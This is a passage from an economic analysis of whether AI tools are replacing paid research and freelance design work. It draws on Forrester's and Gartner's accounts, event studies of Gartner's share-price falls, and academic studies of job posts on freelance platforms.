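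Colony also made predictions that can be used to partly test the explanation. He said in early 2023 that the new product could lead an effort to double contract value in five years, and in early 2024 that contract value would grow again in 2025. Contract value fell 6% in 2025. The transition can explain much of the decline up to 2024, but it cannot easily explain why clients kept leaving after it was supposed to be over. In October 2025 management described retraining the sales force as the last step of the transition. If the transition's end date can keep moving, the explanation becomes about as hard to refute as Gartner's argument about tariffs.

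The company's June 2026 filing also mentions more ordinary explanations for 2025: the economy, uncertainty over US trade policy and an unexpectedly large fall in contract bookings in the first quarter, though the fall in bookings is itself part of what needs explaining.

The size of Forrester's sales force also matters. Forrester's letter to shareholders for 2022 reported that the firm had increased its sales staff by 11% that year and spent much of the year teaching them to sell subscriptions. The firm then cut its sales staff from 709 at the end of 2022 to 511 in June 2026. Contracts from new clients came to a little over $40,000 per salesperson in 2022 and about the same in the year to June 2026. That figure should have fallen if AI had made new clients much harder to win. But it is a rough measure, because firms that cut staff tend to keep their best salespeople, and poor sales are a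 reason to cut staff.

### Consulting, events and job cuts

Forrester's consulting revenue fell by more than a fifth in 2023, while its research revenue fell by 6%. A budget squeeze would produce this pattern, because companies can postpone a consulting project more easily than they can drop a subscription halfway through its term. Forrester was also directing its salespeople towards subscriptions. AI is a less likely explanation for that year, because the tools of 2023 were poor at the work consultants do.

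Later falls have more mixed causes. In 2025 federal agencies pulled back from consulting, and Forrester missed its target in what is usually its best quarter for government sales. In February 2026 it stopped selling strategy consulting, and it expects consulting revenue to fall by a little over 20% this year, mainly for that reason. In the second quarter of 2026, consulting revenue fell 15% at Forrester and 9% at Gartner. This suggests that, besides Forrester's decision to leave the business, both firms were affected by a common cause, which could be AI or tight budgets.

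Forrester's events revenue fell 17% in the same quarter that Gartner's conference revenue grew 15%, so a general loss of interest in conferences cannot be the reason. Forrester had moved some events to smaller regional venues, which cut its event costs by $1.9 million while revenue fell by $1.8 million. It also sold fewer tickets and less sponsorship. Sponsors pay to meet Forrester's clients, and the firm has 36% fewer client companies than at the end of 2022. The decline in its research business therefore probably caused part of the decline in events.

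Forrester's job cuts are weak evidence about the effects of AI. The company cut about 6% of its workforce in January 2025 and 8% in February 2026, both times to bring costs into line with expected revenue. Its staff is a third smaller than at the end of 2022. Forrester does not attribute the cuts to AI doing analysts' work, and falling revenue is enough to explain them.

### Clients' use of Forrester's AI tool

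In autumn 2023, Forrester launched Izola, a tool that answers clients' questions from its research. The tool is now called Forrester AI. Subscribers can also use it inside Microsoft's Copilot at no additional cost, according to Forrester (2026), and, since November 2026, in Slack.

Management reports that clients like the tool but publishes little data to measure this. In July 2026 Colony spoke of "accelerated adoption of Forrester AI" without saying how many clients used it or how often. Renewals provide better evidence. Client retention rose from 74% to 77% in the year to June 2026. In its filing, Forrester attributes the rise mainly to its efforts to retain clients and to AI Access, a self-service subscription launched in the third quarter of 2025 and built around the tool.

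A government agency also signed one of the biggest contracts in Forrester's history for AI Access, according to Spotlight AR's *Forrester Q3 2025 Earnings Recap*. Colony said a price covering the whole organisation would let thousands of the agency's staff use the research. Here AI complemented the analysts' work, because few organisations would have paid for thousands of ordinary licences. But the agency must be paying far less per reader than a traditional subscriber does, and other clients may come to expect the same.

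The 2025 figures contain a hint of that. Client retention rose by four points over the year while wallet retention fell by two, so Forrester kept more of its clients but a smaller share of their spending. Some clients may have swapped a full subscription for the self-service one. If so, AI helped Forrester keep those clients but reduced what they paid. However, clients with shrinking budgets would have switched to any cheaper product Forrester offered, with or without AI.

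The agency's contract may also have made the decline in contract value look smaller in the first half of 2026, when contract value was down only 3% on the year. If the agency signed before the end of September 2025, its contract counts in both totals in the latest comparison, which shows a slightly larger fall of 3.5%.

### Forrester and Gartner compared

| | Forrester | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in contract value before 2022 | 15% in 2021 | double digits in a normal year |
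| Growth in the year to September 2026 | −3.5% | 2.5% |
| Change in contract value, 2022 to 2025 | about −15% | about +18% |
| Client retention, June 2026 | 77% | 85% to 86% |
| Main stated cause of weakness | move to a new product, then the economy | federal cuts, then tariffs and slow decisions |
| Government clients | one of its largest contracts; federal consulting fell in 2025 | federal agencies were under 6% of contract value before the cuts |

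Both firms grew quickly in 2021 and growth has slowed at both since, so the slowdowns probably have a common cause. That cause cannot have been enough by itself to shrink a research firm, since Gartner kept growing. Forrester's own problems are easier to see in the gap between the two firms, which comes almost entirely from how many clients leave. Client retention and wallet retention are both eight points lower at Forrester than in Gartner's technology division, so clients who stay behave much alike at the two firms.

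Gartner's and Forrester's recent results are harder to reconcile with a growing threat from AI. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, Gartner's growth outside its federal business slowed from about 6% to a little over 3%. Over a similar period, Forrester's decline eased from 7% to 3.5%. If clients were steadily replacing analysts with AI, Forrester should have suffered first because its contracts are shorter, and its decline should have steepened as the tools improved. Forrester's recovery from its product change could be hiding such an effect, but only if the effect is smaller than the recovery.

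Evidence on budgets is mixed. *Forresters 2027 Budget Planning Guides* (2026), published in July, reported that business and technology leaders were ready to invest again after a year of restraint. Subscription growth at Forrester and Gartner has not picked up much since, apart from the improvement as Gartner's federal losses faded. *What HubSpot (HUBS) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Byerly, 2026) reported tighter budgets among customers of HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software. Its executives said that these budgets and customers' changing approach to AI had begun to slow purchases in the second quarter of 2026, and that the pressure had grown in the third. Revenue still rose 17%. HubSpot's customers were not replacing analysts, but its experience shows that AI can delay purchases simply because customers are rethinking what they need.

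Across Forrester and Gartner, the early fall in consulting fits tighter budgets better than substitution by AI. Smaller renewals and fewer new clients fit both explanations about equally. The clearest sign of substitution is still the loss of revenue at Gartner's former review websites. Forrester's revenue from reprints, which are copies of its reports that technology vendors give to their own customers, also fell in 2026, and this fits neither explanation neatly. A chatbot cannot give a vendor Forrester's endorsement, but reprints are worth less if the vendor's customers now ask a chatbot which product to buy.

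Comparing general research firms with sellers of information that AI tools cannot find elsewhere, such as credit records or private transaction prices, would be a sharper test. If AI is replacing the work of finding and summarising public material, the sellers of private information should hold up much better. If tighter client budgets are the cause, their growth should slow too. Comparing Gartner with Forrester cannot test this, because they differ much more in size than in what they sell. For example, each reports around 100 client conversations a year per million dollars of research revenue, although they may not count conversations in the same way.

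### What company accounts leave out

Forrester's accounts, like Gartner's, don't show whether a client dropped a licence because of AI or to save money. They also omit companies that ask a chatbot and never become clients. The loss of those companies could appear only as weak sales to new clients. Forrester's sales to new clients fell most in 2024, before AI research tools came into wide use, and have partly recovered since.

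The evidence also leaves out the many research firms, and almost all independent analysts, that publish no accounts. This could bias it in either direction. Small firms that mostly summarise public information may have lost more business to AI than Gartner or Forrester, in which case the public accounts understate the losses. But small firms can also use AI to produce more research with fewer people and take clients from the large ones. If that has happened, some of Forrester's lost clients may still be paying an analyst, but at a firm that publishes no accounts.

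Forrester wrote down $121.5 million of goodwill between the start of 2025 and March 2026. According to its filing, steep falls in its share price prompted the tests that led to the write-downs in the first quarters of both years. Those write-downs therefore add little evidence of lost demand beyond the share price itself.

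## What the falls in Gartner's share price can show

Share prices can move long before contract value does, because a client who loses interest in Gartner's research may be tied to a multi-year contract, while an investor who expects that client to leave can sell shares immediately. This speed is the main argument for treating share prices as evidence about AI. The main objection is that a share price reflects everything investors expect of a company in all future years, as well as the return they want for holding its shares.

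Gartner's shares fell 47.9% over 2025, from about $484 to about $252. They touched $139 on 3 February 2026, according to Dutta, a writer for the market-data site Barchart, and were at about $157 in the middle of the year. By 2 November they had risen by half, to $235, but they fell 13% the next day. Contract value grew slowly throughout, so these swings came almost entirely from changes in investors' expectations.

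### Three results days

Some of the largest moves came on days when Gartner published quarterly results. The fall on 5 August 2025 accounts for $93 of the $232 that the shares lost that year.

| | 5 August 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price the day before | $336.71 | $202.40 | $235.26 |
| Closing price | about $244 | $160.16 | $204.50 |
| Change | −27.6% | −20.9% | −13.1% |
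| S&P 500 index of large US companies | −0.5% | −0.8% | +0.4% |
| Growth in contract value | 5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Full-year revenue forecast | cut | below analysts' forecasts | raised |

On all three days Gartner reported higher earnings per share than analysts had forecast. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Gartner Earnings Due at 6 AM* (2026) counted thirty such quarters in a row before the November results, so investors will have expected another. The share price moves when results differ from investors' actual expectations, which may be well above the published forecasts.

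In August 2025 Gartner reported second-quarter earnings of $3.53 a share, above the forecast of $3.31, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Gartner, Inc. FQ2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). But contract value growth had slowed from 7% to 5% in a quarter. Gartner also cut its revenue forecast for the year from about $6.54 billion to at least $6.45 billion, while analysts had expected $6.57 billion, according to StockStory's *Why Gartner (IT) Shares Are Falling Today* (2025). Its new profit forecast was $11.75 a share, against the $12.29 analysts had expected. The share price fell by more than a quarter, although the new forecasts were only about 2% below analysts' expectations for revenue and 4% below for profit. Rice (2025), in *Why Gartner Stock Cratered 27.6% Today*, attributed the fall to slower contract growth and competition from AI, but named no client or contract that Gartner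 had lost to AI.

In February 2026, the disappointment was Gartner's forecast for the coming year. Gartner expected revenue of at least $6.455 billion and profit of at least $12.30 a share, while analysts had forecast $6.703 billion and $13.52, according to Pedone's *Why Gartner and other IT stocks got slammed on Tuesday*.

Some of that gap may be unrelated to demand for research. Gartner was selling its Digital Markets websites, which had brought in about $230 million in 2025. If its forecast left them out while analysts still counted them, that difference would explain nearly all of the $248 million revenue gap and perhaps 70 cents of the $1.22 profit gap.

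The November fall is the hardest to attribute to bad news. Contract value growth had risen from 1.7% to 2.5%, and Gartner raised its forecasts for revenue, profit and cash flow. Earnings were $3.59 a share, against the $2.84 that analysts expected, according to International Business Times' *Gartner Stock Sinks 17% Despite Earnings Beat and Raised Guidance* (2026). But the shares had risen about 25% in the month before, so the price already reflected expectations of good results. Growth outside the federal business had also hardly changed.

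Analysts valued the company more highly after these results. The next day Morgan Stanley raised its price target from $182 to $192 (Johansen, 2026, *Gartner (NYSE:IT) Stock Price Target Raised at Morgan Stanley*). UBS raised its target from $208 to $220 (Johansen, 2026, *Gartner (NYSE:IT) Given New $220.00 Price Target at UBS Group*). Morgan Stanley's new target was still about 9% below the market price. The shares fell because they had risen above what these analysts thought the company was worth, and they still closed about 9% higher than a month earlier.

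### Measuring an abnormal return

An event study separates a company's own news from the movement of the whole market. For a single company and a single day it has four steps:

1. Choose the event day and an earlier stretch of trading, often about 250 days, that ends some weeks before it.
2. Use that stretch to estimate the share's usual link to the market, *R* = *α* + *βM* + *ε*. Here *R* is the share's return on a given day, *M* is the market's return, and *β* is how many percent the share usually moves when the market moves 1%. The constant *α* is the share's average daily drift, normally close to zero, and *ε* is the part of each day's return that the market does not explain.
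3. On the event day, subtract the return that this equation predicts from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. Divide the abnormal return by the standard deviation of *ε*, which measures the share's ordinary daily swings. If those swings follow a normal distribution, a result beyond 2 or −2 turns up on about one ordinary day in twenty.

On 3 February 2026 Gartner's shares fell 20.87% and the S&P 500 fell 0.84%. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1, the predicted return is −0.84% and the abnormal return is −20.0%. The exact value of *β* makes little difference here, since the abnormal return would be −20.5% with a *β* of 0.5 and −19.6% with a *β* of 1.5.

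Gartner's fall in February 2026 was ten standard deviations if its ordinary daily share price moves have a standard deviation of 2%, almost seven if the figure is 3%, and four if it is 5%. A year of trading before February 2026 includes the previous August's results, and that one day would raise an estimated standard deviation of 2% to about 2.6%, so researchers often leave earlier results days out. On any of these figures, chance is not a sensible explanation of the February fall.

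Smaller falls are harder to tie to a cause. On 4 September 2026 Gartner's shares were down 3.8%, and StockStory's *Why Gartner (IT) Shares Are Sliding Today* (2026) attributed this to a Gartner survey in which only 22% of organizations had successfully scaled up their use of AI. With a daily standard deviation of 2% to 3%, moves of at least that size happen somewhere between one day in eighteen and one day in five, usually without any particular cause. The explanation also fits badly with the idea that AI is replacing Gartner, because slow adoption by its clients should then have been good news. If a fall can be blamed on AI whether adoption is fast or slow, it is weak evidence of AI's effect on the company.

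The choice of comparison matters much more than *β*. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026) gives the index figures for 3 February. The last row below shows the average fall for five companies that sell information to professionals: FactSet, Morningstar, RELX, Wolters Kluwer and Thomson Reuters.

| Comparison | Change on 3 February 2026 | Gartner's extra fall |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.8% | 20.0 points |
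| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −2.2% | 18.7 points |
| Software and services companies in the S&P 500 | −3.8% | 17.1 points |
| Five sellers of professional information | −12.5% | 8.4 points |

Gartner's abnormal return was therefore from −8% to −20%, depending on the benchmark. Subtracting the S&P 500's return leaves in the effect of all the bad news about Gartner and its industry. Subtracting the return of the five information companies removes the effect of whatever hit them all that day. That is right for measuring the effect of Gartner's own forecast, but if the common cause was fear of AI, it removes the effect that a study of AI is meant to measure.

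### Two explanations for 3 February

One possible common cause was the release of plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks on a user's computer, by the AI company Anthropic on Friday 30 January. The plug-ins automate work in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that RELX fell 14% the following Tuesday, Wolters Kluwer about 13%, FactSet 10.5% and Morningstar 9%. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell 16%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*.

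Gartner's disappointing forecast and the AI scare reached investors on the same day. Pedone quotes an analyst at the investment bank Baird who thought that the plug-ins could be driving the falls in technology services shares and that Gartner's results might be adding to them.

Either cause might have been enough on its own. PayPal's forecast for 2026 profit also missed expectations that day, and its shares fell 20%, which Reuters attributed to the forecast alone. Large falls after results are common, including at companies that don't sell research. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) shows Vertex Pharmaceuticals down 19% and the aircraft-parts maker TransDigm down 14% after their results on the afternoon of Gartner's August 2025 fall. However, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell by more than a tenth on the day PayPal fell, although Gartner's forecast did not cover their sales.

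If the AI scare affected Gartner as much as it affected the five information companies, it accounts for 12.5 points of Gartner's fall and the forecast for the other 8.4. But the scare may have affected Gartner less, because Anthropic's best-known plug-in reviews contracts, which is much closer to the business of Thomson Reuters than to advising a chief information officer. If the scare affected Gartner only as much as the average software company, it accounts for at most 4 points and the forecast for 17. The share prices don't show which assumption is better.

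Gartner's results may also have pulled down other companies' shares. Bastian (2026) argues this in *Omnicom Group, Verisk, DXC, Genpact, and Grid Dynamics Shares Plummet*, saying that a 12.8% drop in Gartner's consulting revenue seemed to confirm fears about the industry. Reuters listed one of the same companies, the advertising group Omnicom, among those hit by worries about AI. If Bastian is right, subtracting the other companies' falls from Gartner's removes part of the effect of Gartner's own news.

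The order of events helps a little. Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, reported that RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell first. In November 2026 Gartner published its results at 6 a.m. in New York, three hours after the London market opens. If it published at the same hour in February, any fall in RELX's shares before 11 a.m. in London cannot have been a reaction to Gartner. Minute-by-minute prices would show how much of the publishers' fall came before then. They would be less useful for explaining Gartner's own fall, because investors in New York learned of both its forecast and the publishers' slump before they could trade at full volume.

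The effect of the plug-ins is also hard to separate from other causes. Investors could trade all Monday after the release, but the rout came on Tuesday. That was the software index's fifth daily fall in a row, so the run had begun on Wednesday 28 January, two days before the release. Microsoft's shares were also falling after its results. As with unemployment among exposed workers, part of the change that observers date to an AI launch had started earlier.

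Widening the window around an event gives investors more time to react to the news, but it also includes more unrelated news. Two days after Gartner's November results, the Nasdaq index fell 5% as investors reacted to Democratic gains in the midterm elections, according to *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026). An event study can adjust for the market's fall, but an error of 0.5 in *β* would make Gartner's abnormal return wrong by 2.5 percentage points.

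Even Gartner's one-day fall in November is hard to interpret, because Accenture, IBM and Capgemini also fell that day, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Gartner bricht am Tag der Quartalszahlen ein* (2026). Technology shares as a whole rose 1.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (2026). Investors may have read Gartner's results as a sign of weak demand for technology services, or some other news may have hurt all four companies.

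Researchers usually deal with such problems by averaging over many companies whose events fall on different dates, so that unrelated news cancels out. A study of one company on one day cannot do this, so it can show that Gartner had very bad news on 3 February 2026 but not how much of that news was about AI.

### Why small changes in outlook move the price so much

A simple formula explains how a price can fall by a quarter when a revenue forecast falls by 2%. If a company's cash flow will grow at a steady rate forever, its shares are worth

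price = cash flow / (discount rate − growth).

Cash flow here is the cash per share that the company will produce next year. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand, equal to the return on safe government bonds plus extra for risk.

Suppose a company will produce $10 of cash a share next year and its discount rate is 9%. If investors expect that cash to grow 5% a year, the shares are worth 10 / (0.09 − 0.05) = $250. If they come to expect only 3%, the shares are worth 10 / (0.09 − 0.03) = $167, a third less, even though next year's cash flow is the same and no client has cancelled. A rise in the discount rate from 9% to 11%, with growth still at 5%, also reduces the value to $167.

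The formula makes the August 2025 fall look less extreme. The cut in the profit forecast justifies a fall of about 4%. The rest would follow if investors lowered their long-run growth forecast from 5% to about 3.7%, a plausible response to contract value growth that had just dropped from 7% to 5%. In February, the lower profit forecast justifies a fall of 9%, and the rest would follow from cutting the long-run growth forecast by only about 0.6 percentage points.

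Interest rates do not help explain the falls in August and February. The yield on ten-year US government bonds finished both days unchanged, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) for August and *Stock Market Update* (2026) for February. On 3 November 2026 the yield rose by 0.064 percentage points to 4.958%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Bounces as Chips Lead AI Revival*. A rise of that size would lower the price in the example above by about 1.6%.

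Interest rates matter more over the whole period. The ten-year yield rose by about three-quarters of a point between August 2025 and November 2026, which on its own would cut the price in the example by about 16%. The S&P 500 gained about 20% over the same fifteen months despite the higher rates. Even so, the rise in rates makes it unsafe to read Gartner's whole fall as investors' forecast about its clients.

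The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the growth that a share price implies. Before the August 2025 results, the shares cost about 27 times the profit per share that analysts expected for that year. After the November 2026 results, they cost about 15 times the $13.80 that analysts had expected in mid-2026. Expected profit per share had risen, so the whole fall in price came from investors paying less for each dollar of it.

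If profit approximates cash flow and the discount rate was 9%, investors in August 2025 expected growth of just over 5%. If the discount rate has since risen by as much as the bond yield, investors in November 2026 expect growth of about 3%. Gartner's contract value outside the federal business has been growing at roughly that rate.

This answer depends heavily on the measure of cash. Gartner expects free cash flow, the cash left after investment, of at least $1.235 billion in 2026, or about $19 a share. That is well above its reported profit per share, partly because free cash flow does not deduct the cost of paying staff in shares. With $19 in the formula, the November price implies almost no growth. The price is therefore consistent with either slow growth or stagnation. It implies a shrinking business only if one assumes that investors want a return below 9% or that free cash flow is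 about to fall.

AI could have lowered Gartner's share price without lowering investors' best guess about demand. Jonathan McMullan of the investment firm Schroders told Reuters that the speed of AI's progress "makes long-term valuations harder to defend". An investor who doesn't know whether clients will still pay for research in 2035 may want a higher return for the risk, which raises the discount rate. A two-point rise in the discount rate has the same effect on the price as a two-point fall in expected growth, so it is impossible to tell from the price alone whether investors expect clients to leave or are unsure what clients will do.

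### Share buybacks

Gartner's purchases of its own shares complicate comparisons of both profit and value. It spent about $2 billion on them in 2025, which cut the number of shares by 8%, according to Fintool's *Gartner Stock Plunges 23% Despite Q4 Beat as 2026 Guidance Falls Short* (2026). The number of shares used to calculate earnings per share fell from 75.0 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 63.9 million a year later. That 15% cut raises earnings per share by about 17% even if profit does not change. With the old number of shares, the earnings of $3.59 per share that Gartner reported in November 2026 would have been $3.06.

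Buybacks distort market value (the share price multiplied by the number of shares) in the opposite direction. Gartner's market value halved from about $26 billion just before the August 2025 results to about $13 billion after the November 2026 results, but its share price fell only 39%. Much of the difference is money that Gartner paid to shareholders who sold their shares back to it, so it isn't evidence about clients.

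The price a company pays for its own shares is also a clue to what its managers believe. In the second quarter of 2025 Gartner bought 0.7 million shares for $274 million, or roughly $390 each, according to Gartner (2025). It spent another $282 million between the end of June and the August results. Managers know about renewals before investors do, and they are unlikely to have bought so many shares at those prices if they expected the price to fall by more than a quarter in August. That counts against the idea that Gartner was hiding a collapse. But by November 2026 the shares were trading at about half of what Gartner had paid, which shows that managers with access to every contract can be wrong about what their company is worth.

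### Expected profit and the demand for advice

Shareholders receive what is left after Gartner has paid its costs, so their returns swing much more widely than its sales. Most of those costs don't depend on the number of subscribers. Morningstar's *Gartner Inc Analysis* notes that sending a research report to one more client costs almost nothing, while the experts who write it draw fixed salaries. In the second quarter of 2025, Gartner had revenue of $1,686 million and adjusted operating profit, before depreciation and amortization, of $443 million. Losing 1% of that revenue, with costs unchanged, would have reduced this profit by nearly 4%. Because a moderate fall in demand can produce a large fall in profit, reading a 20% drop in the share price as a 20% drop in demand greatly exaggerates the fall in demand.

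Profit can also fall while demand for advice rises. Suppose a research firm has sales of $100 and costs of $80. If competition from AI forces it to cut prices by 5%, profit falls from $20 to $15. The shares might lose a quarter of their value even though clients read as much research as before. If clients spend the savings on a rival firm or an independent analyst, more analysts could be working than before.

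A firm's shares could also rise as its analysts lost their jobs, if it used AI to produce the same research with half as many analysts and so earned more. *Generative AI and Firm Values*, by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang (2023), found something like this expectation across the US stock market. It scored US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the shares of the companies with the highest scores beat those of the companies with the lowest by about 0.4% a day, which would add up to about 4% over two weeks of trading.

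Investors were mostly betting that exposed companies would benefit from cheaper or more productive labour. The results varied widely within and between industries, so the average does not apply to any one company. The study also covers a period long before AI tools began writing research reports. It is useful here mainly because it shows that AI can raise a company's value by making its workers cheaper to replace. A research firm also faces the risk that its customers will use the same tools instead of buying from it. Gartner's share price reflects the two effects combined, so it cannot show how large each one is.

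On the February 2026 earnings call, Pedone reports, Gartner's chief executive, Gene Hall, said that customers were responding to rapid change, including in AI, "by slowing and deferring everything possible". If he is right, investors were correct to connect AI with weaker sales but wrong about how it weakens them. Delayed purchases could resume once clients settle on their plans, but a client who has replaced Gartner with a chatbot probably won't return.

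### How early share prices can warn of trouble

Share prices may be useful evidence because investors have money at stake and look years ahead. Some of Gartner's record supports this. The shares had already fallen by about 30% in 2025 before the August results, and contract value growth then dropped from 5% to 1% by the end of the year. Someone watching the shares would have learned of the trouble earlier than someone watching only contract value.

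That warning was not necessarily about AI. Federal spending cuts and tariffs, both bad for Gartner, were public knowledge from early 2025. The fall in the share price was an early sign that growth would slow, but it doesn't show which of several known threats investors had in mind.

Much of the later fall does not seem to have been specific to Gartner, because the consulting firm Accenture's shares fell almost as far. By the middle of 2026, Gartner's shares were down 37.6% since January and Accenture's were down 35.3%, according to Dutta. The gap was much wider over the previous twelve months, which included most of Gartner's trouble with federal contracts. Gartner fell 62.7% in that period and Accenture fell 45.2%. The Nasdaq gained 31.1% over the same twelve months, so investors had turned against both companies. AI is a plausible reason, because both sell expertise to large businesses,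 but so is a general squeeze on those businesses' spending.

Some of the falls also reversed too quickly to have been sound forecasts. On 3 February 2026 the shares fell to $139 during the day but closed at $160, 15% above that low. Commenting on that day's trading, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments told Reuters that "the market just shoots first and asks questions later". The price rose by half between the middle of the year and early November, as contract value growth recovered from 1.0% to 2.5%. Investors who sold in February for fear of AI either were too pessimistic or anticipated a decline that has not yet happened.

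Testing whether falls in share prices predict substitution would require data on many companies over several years. One could rank sellers of professional information by how far their shares fell on 3 February 2026, then check whether those that fell furthest later lost the most subscriptions. Gartner's contracts are so long that a fair result for the company probably won't be available until 2028 or later.

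## Illustration and design jobs on freelance platforms

Freelance platforms should show a fall in demand much sooner than Gartner's contracts. On sites such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, clients post a job with a budget and hire one of the freelancers who apply. Clients expect about half of these jobs to take less than three weeks, so a client who finds AI does the work well enough can stop hiring almost at once. Salaried employment responds more slowly because, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out, an ordinary job bundles many tasks and AI may take over only some of them. The platforms also keep a dated record of every job, which lets researchers compare work AI can do with work it can't.

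### Job posts after image generators arrived

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) collected about 1.4 million job posts for *Who Is AI Replacing?* from a large, unnamed global platform, covering July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for, then compared graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, audio services and video services, which they expected AI to affect least. They dated the arrival of image generators to 20 July 2022, the earliest public release among Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2.

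Using difference-in-differences, the study found that posts for image work fell about 17% relative to the comparison jobs over the following year, with falls of 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling. Against the same comparison jobs, posts for writing, software and engineering fell 21% in the eight months after ChatGPT's launch. Posts for writing alone fell 30%.

The result for image generators passes the usual checks. Design posts and comparison posts moved closely together in the year before the generators arrived, and a test that used January 2022 as a false arrival date found a change of only 0.5%. The estimated fall was already about 13% in the months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have caused all of it. However, there were only five kinds of job to compare, which makes it hard to tell a real effect from something peculiar to one of them.

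The size of the effect is less certain. Three alternative methods gave falls of 10%, 12% and 16%. For 3D modelling alone, one method gave a fall of 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. A simpler calculation, based on each job type's share of the platform's posts, gave a much smaller effect.

| Kind of job | Share of posts before image generators | Share in the year after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
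| Data entry | 8.45% | 8.82% | +4% |
| Audio services | 0.87% | 1.06% | +22% |
| Video services | 2.86% | 3.63% | +27% |
| Graphic design | 22.15% | 24.29% | +10% |
| 3D modelling | 5.45% | 5.95% | +9% |

The combined share of the three comparison jobs rose 11%, from 12.2% of posts to 13.5%. Graphic design rose 10%, so it fell only about 1% relative to their combined total. It rose 5% relative to data entry and fell 14% relative to video services. If demand for online video was growing for unrelated reasons, that growth would appear in the results as a loss for design. The same calculation for writing after ChatGPT gives a fall of about 29%, close to the published 30%, so the result for writing is much more robust than the one for images.

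Part of the gap between 1% and 17% comes from weighting. The main estimate gives each of 61 countries the same weight, so a fall in a country with few posts counts as much as one in the United States. Another part may come from logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add one to every count, which shrinks the measured change in rare jobs. Suppose weekly design posts in a country fall from 20 to 15 and audio posts from 4 to 3. Both fell by a quarter, but after adding one, design appears to fall about 5% relative to audio.

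The shares for each year and for the whole period imply that posts on this platform fell by roughly a quarter between the two years. The average country had about two audio posts a week and nearly fifty for design, so if Demirci and colleagues added one to their counts, some of their 17% is an artefact. The method that gave the 12% figure avoids this problem by working directly with counts. A fall of around a tenth is easier to defend than 17%, and the loss in total posts may have been smaller still.

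Rising interest rates are at least as plausible a cause of the 3D modelling result as image generators. The skills that clients most often listed for these jobs include AutoCAD, building architecture and interior design, and higher rates hurt construction in the same months. In 2022 Midjourney could replace some pictures of unbuilt houses, but it could not produce a model that a builder could work from.

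### What designers on Upwork earned

Job posts can disappear without any particular freelancer losing much work, so data on individual freelancers is useful too. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the public work histories of about 81,000 people on Upwork. It compares freelancers who sold design, image editing and art with those in occupations that image generators barely affected, leaving out writers. It treats everything after April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2, as the period with AI. The general public couldn't use DALL-E 2 freely until September, so this period includes several months with few users, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

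Designers and artists got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than they otherwise would have. They were also 1.4 percentage points less likely to get any job in a given month.

These percentages are far below 17%, but the 2.1% understates the loss. Freelancers in the sample found work in only 24% of months, so the data contain many zeros. The transformation used to handle them approximates a percentage change only when the numbers are fairly large. A drop of 1.4 points from 24% means that about 6% fewer freelancers were working in a given month, which is a better measure of the effect. The earnings figure has the same problem, and would change if earnings were counted in cents instead of dollars.

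About a third of the freelancers held Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and designers with the badge lost about as much as designers without it. Designers whose past clients had been more satisfied lost more, as did those who had earned more on the site before. Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may have used AI to catch up, or that the best ones kept charging more when clients had a cheap alternative. A simpler explanation is that freelancers who rarely work have little to lose. The finding is good evidence that skill did not protect designers, but weak evidence that AI hurt the best ones most.

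Designers may still have responded differently according to skill. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues cite a study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023) of a site where designers compete for the same brief. After image generators appeared, weaker designers left the site and stronger ones moved to more complex tasks. Hui and colleagues could not have seen such departures because they collected profiles only once, in April 2023, and closed accounts were missing. If the designers who lost most were the most likely to leave, Hui and colleagues' estimate of the loss is too small.

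### A study that counted design as unaffected

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) covers more than three million job posts from an unnamed platform between January 2021 and September 2023. The researchers divided the posts into 116 groups by skill and used a language model to help label each group according to what ChatGPT could do at its launch. Twelve groups were substitutable, meaning that a non-expert with ChatGPT could do the job about as well as a freelancer. Another 59 were complementary, and 45 were unaffected.

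Posts for substitutable work, mostly writing and translation, fell 24% relative to the unaffected groups. Much of that gap comes from a 17% rise in posts in the unaffected groups. The published estimate that substitutable posts themselves fell 7% comes from subtracting 17 from 24, but the coefficients imply a fall of about 11%. Short jobs accounted for most of the loss. Posts for blog writing fell 20% and those for "About us" pages 59%, while posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled.

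The choice of comparison group matters most for illustrators. ChatGPT could not draw in 2022, so the study mostly classed graphic design and illustration as unaffected jobs. Demirci and colleagues counted design among the jobs hurt by AI over much the same period. If design was losing posts to image generators, AI had also reduced demand in part of the comparison group, and the study understates the effect on writers.

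Teutloff and colleagues checked this by dropping every group in which graphic design was an important skill, and their results hardly changed. But this check could easily miss a fall in design work. If five of the 45 groups had fallen 17% relative to the others, removing them would move the comparison average by only about two percentage points. The study therefore doesn't show whether design work fell.

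### Other causes of the fall

Difference-in-differences removes whatever affects all jobs equally, so a shrinking platform does not by itself invalidate these studies. Teutloff and colleagues also found effects on a platform where total posts were growing and the number of visitors was steady. But the method does not remove causes that affect design more than data entry, such as the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. A firm can put off a new logo more easily than it can stop processing its orders.

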